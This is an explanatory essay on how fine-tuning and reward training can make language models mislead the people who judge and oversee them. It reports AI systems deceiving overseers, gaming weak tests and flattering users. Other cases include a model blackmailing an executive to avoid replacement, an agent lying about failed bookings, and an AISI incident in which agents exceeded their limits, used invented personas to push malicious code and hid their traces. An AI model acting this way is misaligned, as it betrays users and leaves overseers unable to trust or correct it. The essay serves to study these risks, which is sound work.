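The harm sometimes spread further. Vaugrante and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 100 misleading trivia answers and gave it 150 unrelated prompts, many of them provocative. An automatic classifier scored the responses from 0 to 1 by how likely a reader would be to find them toxic. The average score rose from 0.18 to 0.26 for GPT-4o, and from 0.20 to 0.32 for Gemini 1.5 Pro in the same test. The researchers used only the most toxic of ten responses to each prompt, so these scores are closer to the models' worst behaviour than to their usual behaviour.

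The true answers may explain why the lying stayed within one subject. Someone who lies about everything would be unlikely to give 1,200 correct answers, but someone who lies only about music would give that mixture of true and false answers. The experiments don't test this explanation, because the researchers measured toxicity in models with different training.

Good conduct can also spread from one field to another. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic situations. The models improved on dozens of tests, including some outside the fields they had trained on, and the gains persisted when people tried to provoke bad behaviour.

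### Later training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues explain these results with a version of the RLHF conditioning hypothesis that they call the persona selection model. On this view, later training mostly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. The strictest form of the theory treats fine-tuning as the same kind of updating as in the untested program example, so each training answer raises the share of characters who would have given it. A person who slips security holes into someone else's code is more likely to be malicious in other ways, so training on such code makes a malicious Assistant more likely.

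The theory also explains why the educational examples did no harm. When a user asks for insecure code, both honest and malicious programmers would write it, so the answer doesn't show which kind wrote it. Developers use this in a method called inoculation prompting. They change the request in a training example so that an unwanted answer becomes an acceptable response, and the model then doesn't become broadly misaligned.

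Similar reasoning applies to small lies. A company that wants its assistant to keep some instructions confidential could reward it for saying that it has no instructions, or for saying that it can't discuss them. Either answer protects the secret, but according to Marks and colleagues, rewarding the false one would favour a character who is more willing to lie. Such an assistant might also lie to its overseers.

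Experiments at Anthropic suggest that a character's reasons matter too. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant passed up a chance to misbehave. This reduced misbehaviour in similar tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the assistant thinking through its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Without that reasoning, the examples don't show whether the assistant was being honest or just hadn't noticed the opportunity.

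Evidence from inside the networks also supports the theory. Marks and colleagues describe research that found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that became stronger in versions with emergent misalignment. Artificially strengthening the pattern made the model misbehave more, and weakening it made the model misbehave less. The pattern also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. This suggests that fine-tuning had made an existing type of character more prominent, as the theory predicts.

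If later training selects a character, the text a model was trained on beforehand should affect which character it selects. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both the same fine-tuning. The models adopted different values because of the difference in documents.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how robust this effect is, using models with up to 110 billion weights. The task was to choose which of five trading ships to send on a voyage. They first trained some models on documents about dispatchers who followed a fair-minded charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximised profit. They then trained the models on 8,192 examples in which both principles led to the same choice. When the principles later conflicted,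 the choices of the model trained on the charter documents matched the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the training examples, or 2%, with ones in which profit took priority. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it had read 190 million tokens of text for that stage. Yet in conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. An overseer who interviewed the model about its principles would have learned little about how it would act.

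The ship experiment is artificial, and most of its conditions used a single training run. But it gives a reason to doubt that good stories about AI could protect a model from later training that sometimes rewarded misleading its overseers. In some reinforcement learning runs, the model quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning and then chose profit anyway.

Persona selection may also leave out deception that could arise from the way a model chooses its characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it might switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. If it switches to Bob, no character lies, because Bob doesn't know, but the user is still deceived,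 and examining the Assistant's honesty wouldn't reveal it.

An experiment by Marks and colleagues suggests that later training affects more than the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to decide between a harmless probability problem and a request for help poisoning a city's water. The model had to continue the user's words, which meant predicting how the coin landed. It chose the side that led to the probability problem 88% of the time and the other side 1% of the time. Over many versions of the test, the base model was usually close to even. The later training had biased the prediction towards the outcome the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues say that the Assistant's traits might be affecting other text the model writes, or that the network itself might have acquired the preference.

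### How human-like is the result?

The idea of an AI with a human-like character challenges the view that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They expect today's methods to produce a tangle of alien drives that merely happen to earn high rewards in training. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, examined this argument in a December 2025 talk and found some reason to doubt that AI motives will be alien. Evolution shaped animals that had no concept of reproductive fitness and so could not aim at it, whereas a language model learns human concepts such as goodness from the start. Developers have also found it fairly easy to make decent assistants, and he thinks people who treat every strange failure as evidence of alien motives should count these successes too.

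Carlsmith still considers alien motives plausible, because AI systems work very differently from people and sometimes behave very oddly. He cites a model's private reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which worries about being watched alternate with the meaningless refrain "they parted illusions". It is hard to find a human character who would think like that. He also calls emergent misalignment weird, although human ideas about what sort of person writes bad code seem to have shaped it.

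A human-like AI wouldn't necessarily be safe either. People lie to protect themselves, and a person whom others could retrain or switch off at will, as they can an AI, might have strong reasons to. But strange motives don't have to lead to disaster. Image-recognition programs make mistakes no person would make, yet they often work well on pictures unlike those they trained on. According to Carlsmith, safety depends on how an AI behaves in situations where failure would be catastrophic, and researchers can study much of that by training models in different ways and testing them on new cases. A model that was deliberately hiding its intentions would make those tests unreliable, so researchers would first need another way to rule out such deception.

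None of these experiments compared frontier models pretrained with and without stories about treacherous AI. Tice and colleagues made this comparison only with small models, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip. OpenAI and Anthropic trained models on added documents after the models had already been trained on the usual text. Anthropic has used its methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5 and reports improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with scale. The experiments also relied on written choices, simulated situations and automatic grading, so they didn't measure whether the training text makes a model more likely to manipulate a real person who is checking its work. In OpenAI's tests of conversation and agent behaviour, additional reinforcement learning made more difference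 than the choice between good and bad documents.

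## Does later training teach models to mislead the people who judge them?

Suppose a model has repaired one of two faults in a program and has to report to a person who will rate the report. It can say that one fault remains, or it can say that the program now works. The person has a few minutes, runs the program once and sees nothing wrong. The rating is then

rating = true quality + judge's error

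Training on human approval rewards the sum of a report's actual quality and the judge's error in rating it. A report that adds four points to that error therefore gets the same reward as one that is four points better.

To put invented numbers on the example, suppose the honest report has a true quality of 6 and the judge rates it correctly. The false report has a true quality of 3, but the judge overrates it by 4 points, so it scores 7. At first, the model gives the false report 10% of the time. Reward training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. A smaller β means stronger training.

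| Training | Share of false reports | Average rating | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Moderate (β = 0.5) | 45% | 6.5 | 4.6 |
| Strong (β = 0.25) | 86% | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Training can teach a model to mislead its judge if the model occasionally gives a false report and the judge prefers it. The model doesn't need to plan to fool anyone or know that a judge exists. A developer who saw only the ratings would think the model was improving.

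Random mistakes by a judge do much less damage than mistakes that correlate with something the model can produce, such as a confident tone. A judge who is sometimes too generous and sometimes too harsh, regardless of the answer, slows training down without pushing it in any direction. Real raters seem to make the more damaging kind of mistake. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two sets of human ratings and found that raters' inconsistency leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

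### Agreeing with the user

The best-known product of rating errors is sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes it more common. Suppose the model starts by agreeing with a user's false belief a fraction p of the time. Under an idealised version of reward training, that fraction changes by

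p(1 − p) × (W₁ − W₀) / W

W₁ is the average of e^(reward/β) over the answers that agree, W₀ is the average over the answers that don't, and W is the average over all answers. Sycophancy therefore grows if W₁ is larger than W₀. When β is small, a few agreeing answers with very high rewards can make W₁ larger.

The factor p(1 − p) matters too, because it is close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user, which leaves little for training to amplify. A model that is sure of its facts, whatever the user thinks, is therefore fairly well protected from this effect.

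Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour replies that agree with a user's mistake. Developers train these models to imitate human ratings because asking people about every answer would take too long. The researchers took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, sometimes as mild as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The replies that agreed got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

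On the other prompts, correction scored higher. The researchers also had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of replies grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the rest. So training on human approval makes models more or less truthful depending on whether raters reward the truth.

Raters might prefer agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that if shared misconceptions matter, the problem should be worst when the person who wrote the question also rates the answer. In 2025, OpenAI attributed a bout of flattery in ChatGPT partly to giving short-term user feedback too much weight.

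Developers could subtract points whenever a model endorses a false belief. In the example of the two reports, taking one point off the false report would cancel its advantage and keep its share at 10%. But developers would need a program that reliably recognises these endorsements. Some are implicit, as when a reply mentions only the evidence on the user's side, and training would favour whatever kinds the program missed.

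### Judges who make predictable mistakes

Hofstätter, Wood and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to judge answers about short passages as true or false, but reversed the labels for every question about fruit so that it would misjudge them. They then trained other models on the answers this judge accepted, or used its verdicts as rewards. The apparent goal, to give answers that the judge considered true, was harmless.

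The models learned to give false answers about fruit. Larger models needed fewer mistaken judgments to learn this and were better at limiting the false answers to fruit. When every training question was about fruit, the models also gave false answers about other subjects.

The researchers also tried to find out whether the models had simply become confused by changing the passage and comparing the answers. When the passage stated that apples had little potassium, a trained version of GPT-3.5 answered that they had a lot. When the passage stated the opposite, the model answered that apples were not a good source. The model had to use the information in the passage to contradict it both times. When asked whether it was sure that apples were square, it insisted that they were. These dialogues are anecdotes, and in one scenario the model acted as if it really believed bananas were green. Hofstätter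 and colleagues argue that the models meant to deceive, but they describe this argument as informal.

A judge with reversed labels is an extreme case. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) set out to test ordinary training with real people. In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. This imitated the human evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests in a pilot study.

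The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. The readers had three minutes per answer and the programmers had ten. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them whether an answer came from the model before or after reward training.

| Task | Change in share of answers people approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
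|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more correct, but the reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The programming model wrote tangled code, so evaluators relied on their own simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed. Evaluators put in about as much effort as before, or slightly more. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on the correct verdicts instead, it became more accurate, and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that errors in the reward caused the misleading answers.

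The programming reward came from an automatic check, so this kind of reward can also teach a model to mislead. The risk depends on how much of the task the check covers. A proof checker covers the whole proof, while two easy tests cover a small part of a program.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later challenged the reading result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They found that the original code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the stories at all. A model trained this way can't learn to answer correctly, and its reward can only depend on how good its argument sounds. When they reran the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer to nearly every question.

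They then repaired the general-reward version by giving both the model and the reward model the full story, switching to a newer model, and letting it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The full stories therefore account for most of the gain, and the original fall in accuracy depended on details of the setup.

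Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how people would have judged the repaired model. They left the task-specific version alone and looked only briefly at the programming task, where the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. They accept that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead, but argue that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in a normal training run.

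That seems right. The people in the experiment did accept more wrong answers, but the reading models were trained under conditions where they could improve only by becoming more persuasive. Some overseers are in a similar position to the reward model, because they see a report of an agent's work and can't check most of it. But the agent usually knows what it did, so it could report honestly, which the reading models mostly could not.

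### Users who press a thumb

Companies can also train models on feedback from users, such as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. This feedback costs little, but users see less than a careful grader would and may prefer a pleasant answer to a useful one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this kind of training with simulated users, each played by another language model. They started from a version of Llama 3 that had already been through safety training and behaved well in most of their tests.

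In one setting, a user asked the model to make a booking, such as a flight, and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned it. Within a few rounds of training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of the trip. In a setting that resembled therapy, users who wanted to do something harmful gave good feedback when the model encouraged them, and it learned to encourage them.

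Most real people wouldn't reward that, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with only 2% of users responding this way. The model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Developers who looked at average behaviour would have seen almost nothing wrong. The model scored about the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

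Two remedies worked poorly. Mixing in conventional safety examples, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, removed little of the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, though it improved scores on the safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about successful bookings but learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to notice.

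Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write private reasoning before it answered. In that reasoning, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading the situation. An overseer searching the reasoning for open malice would rarely have found any.

The study's obvious weakness is that its users were simulated, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The results show what a model learns from feedback that people can be manipulated into giving, but not how common such feedback is. With paid graders, a model normally knows nothing about the individual who will grade it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that many graders share. It can learn much more about an overseer who works with it for weeks.

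*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in a simulated shop. A user wants a product with some feature, such as 5G, but can see only the price. The assistant may know that the cheapest product has the feature, know that it doesn't, or have no information. The table shows how often a small Llama 3 model claimed that the product had the feature, before and after training for immediate user satisfaction.

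| What the assistant knew | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. Those estimates changed much less than its claims did. The model could still identify whether the product had the feature, but its claims to the customer depended on this much less than before.

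### What capable models have done

All of these experiments used small models, most of them now several years old. Larger models have been through far more training of several kinds, and outsiders rarely know the details, so tests can show whether these models mislead people but can't isolate the effect of human approval.

The best-known tests come from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), which gave models control of a fictional company's email. In the emails, a model could discover that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive dropped the plan. Nobody had told them to use blackmail, but the researchers had supplied the threat of replacement, the secret and the means to use it, and had left few other ways to avoid being replaced. The result shows that a capable model can put pressure on a person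 who has power over it, but it doesn't show how often that would happen in an ordinary office.

Models also often attempt persuasion simply because someone tells them to. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) wrote 600 statements and instructed models to persuade a sceptical user of each one. The statements ranged from harmless facts to incitement to violence, and 100 of them were about undermining human control of AI. Another model played the user, and a third decided whether each message was an attempt to persuade. Many leading models often tried to persuade the user on harmful topics. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS.

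The study counted attempts whether or not they would have worked, so it tested willingness. As in Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments, the researchers supplied the goal. Kowal and colleagues say that obeying an explicit instruction is different from hiding a plan of one's own. An overseer can conclude that a model's refusal to manipulate is unreliable when a third party gives the order, such as a company that deploys the model and wants to mislead its own customers.

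In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether some models are consistently more manipulative than others. If so, developers could test for it once and choose the less manipulative models. The researchers ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, where the models bargained, argued for false claims in front of a jury of other models, shared a common fund, sold products, sat on a selection committee and sorted a user's email. The researchers varied the instructions, from forbidding manipulation to permitting it, the reward for success, and how much manipulation would help.

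They then ranked the models by how much they manipulated in each of the first five settings when the instructions allowed it. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated. The average correlation over the ten pairs of settings was 0.055. The model that manipulated most in the debates manipulated least when selling products.

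With only six models, any one of these correlations could be far off by chance, so the study can't rule out a weak common trait. The models were also ranked on what they do with permission, which may differ from what they do unasked. Even so, the result is a good reason not to clear a model for one job just because it behaved well in another.

The email setting is the closest to oversight. The model sorted messages for a user while a hidden instruction from the company discouraged it from passing on messages about a certain topic, such as billing complaints. Claude Opus 4.7 almost never buried those messages. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, buried important messages on the topic 72 percentage points more often than other important messages when the instructions allowed it, and still about 20 points more often when they forbade it from letting the topic affect its sorting.

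### The incident of July 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported a case outside a simulation. It had set agents a cybersecurity challenge inside a simulated network, but they also had access to the real internet, and the developers' filters against misuse were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published in August, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

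In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, and maintainers decide which changes to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several people and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow.

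The agent needed the maintainer's approval, so the maintainer was acting as its overseer. The agent tried to deceive the maintainer without being instructed to, and the maintainer wasn't fooled. The incident is therefore a real example of both halves of the question.

The conditions were unusual. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had to exceed its limits to solve the challenge, although agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed. Nobody had told them what they must not do on the internet. AISI is not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent it thought they were part of a fictional test. AISI tests the models and doesn't sell them, and it admits in its report that it had no live monitoring and had failed to reconsider internet access as models improved. Even so, some commentators suspected a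 stunt to show off how powerful the models were, according to the legal news service Out-Law.

The deception in this incident also had a different purpose from that in the rating experiments. The maintainer stood in the agent's way, and AISI's explanation is that the agent did all this to complete its task. It wasn't trying to earn the maintainer's good opinion of its work. Developers reward agents for completing tasks, often using an automatic check of the final result. If an agent in training reached that result by misleading someone, it would still earn the reward. Replacing human ratings with checkable rewards would remove the incentive to flatter a judge, but could leave an incentive to get round anyone in the agent's way. AISI's account doesn't establish that Mythos 5 learned the behaviour like this.

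### Does it count as deception?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers are too quick to call models' behavior strategic deception. They borrow a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum automatically plays dead when it feels threatened. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe, and would play differently against someone who had seen the cards. Only the poker player deceives strategically, and to show that a model does the same, a researcher has to establish what it believes, what it wants and what it expects the other party to believe.

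It is hard to tell a strategic lie from a trained reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play in the garden may understand that its owner will think it needs the toilet, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. One way to start finding out is to watch what the dog does when its owner is clearly sceptical. Similarly, we could tell the booking agent that the user can see the tool's error messages. A strategic liar should then stop claiming success, because the lie would no longer work, while a model with a trained reflex might carry on.

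Several of the experiments include part of such a test. The model that contradicted every passage about apples was using the facts, but nobody varied what its listener knew. In Zaman and colleagues' bargaining game, each side stated how much it valued a pot of tokens and received a share in proportion. When the researchers made the penalty for misstatement so large that lying always lost, five of the six models almost stopped lying. That fits the behavioural definition of strategic deception, which requires the answer to change with the incentive, but it doesn't show that the models were thinking about what the other side believed.

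Staged scenarios are also hard to interpret, because a model told that it is a character with a secret may treat the scenario as fiction and play along. Prompts can also change what a model takes to be true, so a false statement made in one context may be sincere. Smith and colleagues allow that models may deceive strategically, but argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, and so can't tell whether a proposed lie detector for AI works. Wen and colleagues ran into this problem with a method that looks for tell-tale activity inside the network. It was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but hardly better than guessing on the models from their own experiment.

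There is also a view that models often look dishonest without having any coherent motive. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, from the bullshitter, who doesn't care what the truth is. Liang and colleagues turned this into a measure,

bullshit index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between how likely a model thinks a statement is and whether it asserts it. An honest model has an r near 1 and a consistent liar has one near −1, so both have an index near 0. Training for user satisfaction moved the shop assistant towards indifference. It claimed that products had the wanted feature more or less whatever it knew, and a customer would have been wrong to infer the opposite of what it said. The low correlations between settings in Zaman and colleagues' study fit this view as well, since a model with one steady aim of deceiving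 people should have been more consistent.

This description fits much of the evidence, and it counts against the idea that training on approval produces a model that is secretly hostile to its overseers. It is less comforting to people who rely on the model's reports, because a customer who buys the wrong phone has lost the money whether the assistant lied or didn't care. A model that is indifferent to truth can also have a very steady preference for whatever earns approval, which is enough to make it unreliable when the truth would disappoint its overseer.

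The distinction matters more once overseers react. Smith and colleagues suggest that developers can deal with sycophancy by measuring it and adjusting the training, whereas a strategic deceiver might work against the measurement. The booking experiment is harder to classify, because training produced a way round the filter without the model needing any insight into why lies were no longer rewarded. The agent in AISI's test is closer to the poker player, because it changed what it did over many steps in response to a particular person's suspicion. If it thought that person was part of a game, however, we can infer less from its behaviour about how it would treat someone it believed was real.

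### Does more reinforcement learning weaken what models learned from people?

Reward training starts from the habits a model learned from human text, including honest ones, and changes how often the model follows them. In the example of the two reports, one round of moderate training raised the share of false reports from 10% to 45%. If the developer runs two more rounds, each starting from the previous result, the share rises to 86% and then 98%. Even an answer that the model first gives once in a million tries would pass 50% after seven such rounds, if it came up during training. An answer that rare may never come up, which is one way good habits at the start can protect a model.

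The experiments suggest that the protection can be weak. The model in Williams and colleagues' study lost much of its good behaviour within a few rounds of further training, despite earlier safety training. In the trading-ship experiment of Baines and colleagues, a small share of contrary examples outweighed a large amount of text about a fair-minded charter. Even small rewards can have this effect if they consistently favour the same behaviour.

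However, this training can change when a model tells the truth more than whether it can. After training entirely on fruit questions, one of Hofstätter and colleagues' models, Llama 2, answered truthfully only 15% of the time. When the prompt began with two correct answers on unrelated subjects, the figure rose to 48%. GPT-3.5, a larger model, improved less, from 13% to 27%. The shop assistant also kept most of its knowledge of the products, even though it stopped reporting what it knew.

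More reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model less honest. It weakens human habits wherever the reward favours different behaviour, and many human habits are bad. Shapira and colleagues' selection made answers less sycophantic where the reward favoured correction, and Wen and colleagues' model became more accurate when they rewarded it for being right.

Long agent tasks are a harder case, since the reward may depend on the result and not on how the agent treated people along the way. Before July 2026, AISI did not think it was clearly necessary to tell agents to leave real people alone, because their developers had already trained them to behave well. It now recommends that testers assume a capable model may go beyond its task, and that they limit in advance what it could do.

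## Why might deceiving people be harder for AI than mathematics?

Ngo wrote to Yudkowsky in 2021 that "human brains have been optimised very little for doing science." He concluded that it should be much easier to build an AI as good at science as Einstein than one equally good at taking over the world, or at other things humans evolved to do. Dealing with other people is one of those things. Early humans needed to know whom they could trust and whom they could fool, but they rarely needed mathematics. If Ngo is right, there should be a period when AI systems are better than people at research but not yet at deceit. Researchers could use those systems to help make later ones safe.

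*How good are humans at mathematics?*, a blog post from 2023, argues that natural selection for mathematical ability has been very weak, and that people can do mathematics only because some survival skills, such as pattern recognition, also help with proofs. Computers are better suited to it. Mathematics has fixed rules, like chess, so in principle a machine could find a proof of any provable theorem by trying every sequence of steps. There are far too many sequences to try, but a language model could guess which steps are worth trying. Language models were still bad at mathematics when the post appeared, but it correctly predicted that AI would soon overtake people.

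Yudkowsky agreed with Ngo's claim "in a certain broad sense", but replied that people who don't know what two abilities have in common will overestimate how far one can advance without the other. Humans prove theorems with reasoning that evolved for making stone axes and handling other humans, so he thought skill at proofs could also carry over to handling people. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would also nearly teach it to drive blue ones. Mathematicians set smaller goals on the way to a theorem, and a manipulator plans in much the same way.

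Ngo answered that ignorance can also cause the opposite mistake, because people tend to lump abilities together when they don't know how each one works. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be more likely to assume that anything that can see can also hear.

They disagreed less about formal proofs. Yudkowsky thought it would plausibly be much easier to build a superhuman theorem prover without goals of its own if it only had to output machine-checkable proofs. He thought science was more dangerous, partly because people have to understand and judge the results. A system that has to satisfy a human judge can benefit from knowing how that judge thinks.

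Even if Ngo's ordering is correct, it gives overseers only limited protection. The ordering is about when AI will become better than people at deceit, but a deceiver can succeed without being better than every human, as ordinary fraudsters do when they sometimes fool auditors. How easily an AI could fool an overseer also depends on how well people notice lies, which the ordering doesn't cover. The comparison with mathematics is more useful for asking how an AI could become good at deceit.

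### Successful lies look like true statements

A published proof usually leaves out the mathematician's failed attempts, but it contains the steps that prove the result. Someone can check those steps a century later without knowing anything about the author.

A successful lie leaves a much less useful record. Suppose a supplier emails a customer to say that a delivery left on Monday, when it is still in the warehouse. If the customer never finds out, the email looks just like thousands of honest ones. If the customer does find out, they may complain or sue, leaving a record that the email was a lie. The known lies are therefore mostly ones that eventually failed.

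Suppose people tell 1,000 lies, half skilful and half clumsy, and others discover 5% of the skilful lies and 50% of the clumsy ones. The known lies would then consist of 25 skilful ones and 250 clumsy ones, so skilful lies would make up only 9% of known lies despite being half of all lies. A model that learned about lying from known lies would get a poor idea of what works.

But a model doesn't need a label to learn the wording, because training on the supplier's email teaches it to write similar ones. A good lie resembles an honest statement, so a model that can write a convincing honest email can also write a convincing dishonest one. The email leaves out the situation behind it, including what the supplier knew, why the customer seemed unlikely to check, and what the supplier would have said if the customer had asked for a tracking number.

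Some successful deceptions become public later, through court files on frauds that worked for years and memoirs by former spies and swindlers. These accounts are useful but scarce compared with published mathematics, and a retired swindler may exaggerate. Novels have plenty of successful liars, but the novelist decides whether the lies succeed.

AI companies may have better records of deception than the internet does. When an agent works on a program, its log can include both what it did and what it told its overseer. Developers can compare the two to find false reports, then use those examples to train models to be honest. But anyone who wanted a deceptive model could use the same logs to find the false reports that overseers had accepted.

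### How mathematics got beyond imitation

If a model perfectly imitated mathematicians, it would get stuck on the same problems they do. Predicting text can take more skill than writing it, as Yudkowsky argued, but a model won't necessarily use that extra skill in its answers. When it continues a mediocre student's homework, for example, the best prediction is a mediocre proof.

A checkable reward provides a way past this limit. Suppose a model's attempts at a theorem succeed once in 1,000 tries. If it makes 5,000 independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

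1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

When a language model makes many attempts at a proof, a proof checker can pick out the one that works. Training the model on that proof makes similar attempts more common, which can help it prove harder theorems. This doesn't require anyone to have written the proof before or to understand it.

The same method could improve persuasion if something could reliably choose the most persuasive message. Suppose a model writes n messages whose real persuasiveness varies with a standard deviation of σ, and a scoring program picks the one it rates highest. If the scores have a correlation of r with real persuasiveness, and both follow a normal distribution, the average gain over a random message is

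r × m(n) × σ

where m(n) is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.63 for 12 draws and 3.24 for 1,000. A perfect scorer choosing from 12 messages would gain 1.63σ. A scorer with a correlation of 0.3 would gain only 0.97σ, even if it could choose from 1,000. Generating more messages is therefore a poor substitute for knowing which ones work.

Checkable rewards can take a system far beyond what people have written. One example is OpenAI's 2026 proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which holds that certain systems of equations are extremely hard to solve even approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for many years, wrote that the proof used a bizarre and completely new code (a way of representing information with built-in redundancy), and called the construction "alien craziness". Aaronson (2026) quotes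 her messages in *The Mathocalypse* and reports that apparently almost none of the 372 results OpenAI released that day were yet understood by any human. A month later, Moshkovitz gave a three-hour lecture on the proof, though she didn't reach one part of the analysis (Aaronson, 2026, *More podcasts, conversations, talks*).

People could trust the proof before they understood it because OpenAI had also written it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step. Mathematicians have often had to judge for themselves whether an argument was convincing, and they are sometimes wrong. In 2019, Aaronson blogged about a proposed proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis had posed, but the proof turned out to be wrong. When an AI proved the conjecture in November 2026, it provided a Lean certificate, and human experts had also reviewed the proof.

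AI systems also make mistakes when there is no formal check. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 20 November people had retracted several AI results that lacked a Lean certificate, but had not needed to retract any that had one.

Checking proofs has also become much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) cites a rule of thumb that a person takes 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook into formal code. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, would take 132,800 hours. OpenAI needed 17 hours to check its proof in Lean. The factor of 20 is a guess, but OpenAI's check would still be far faster if the real figure were much lower.

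### Could a model fool the proof checker?

Proof checking can also go wrong. Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that the main worry is that someone might translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so the program would check a proof of a different theorem. The checking software can also contain bugs. Aaronson thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses to "prove" something false, though he saw no sign that this was happening.

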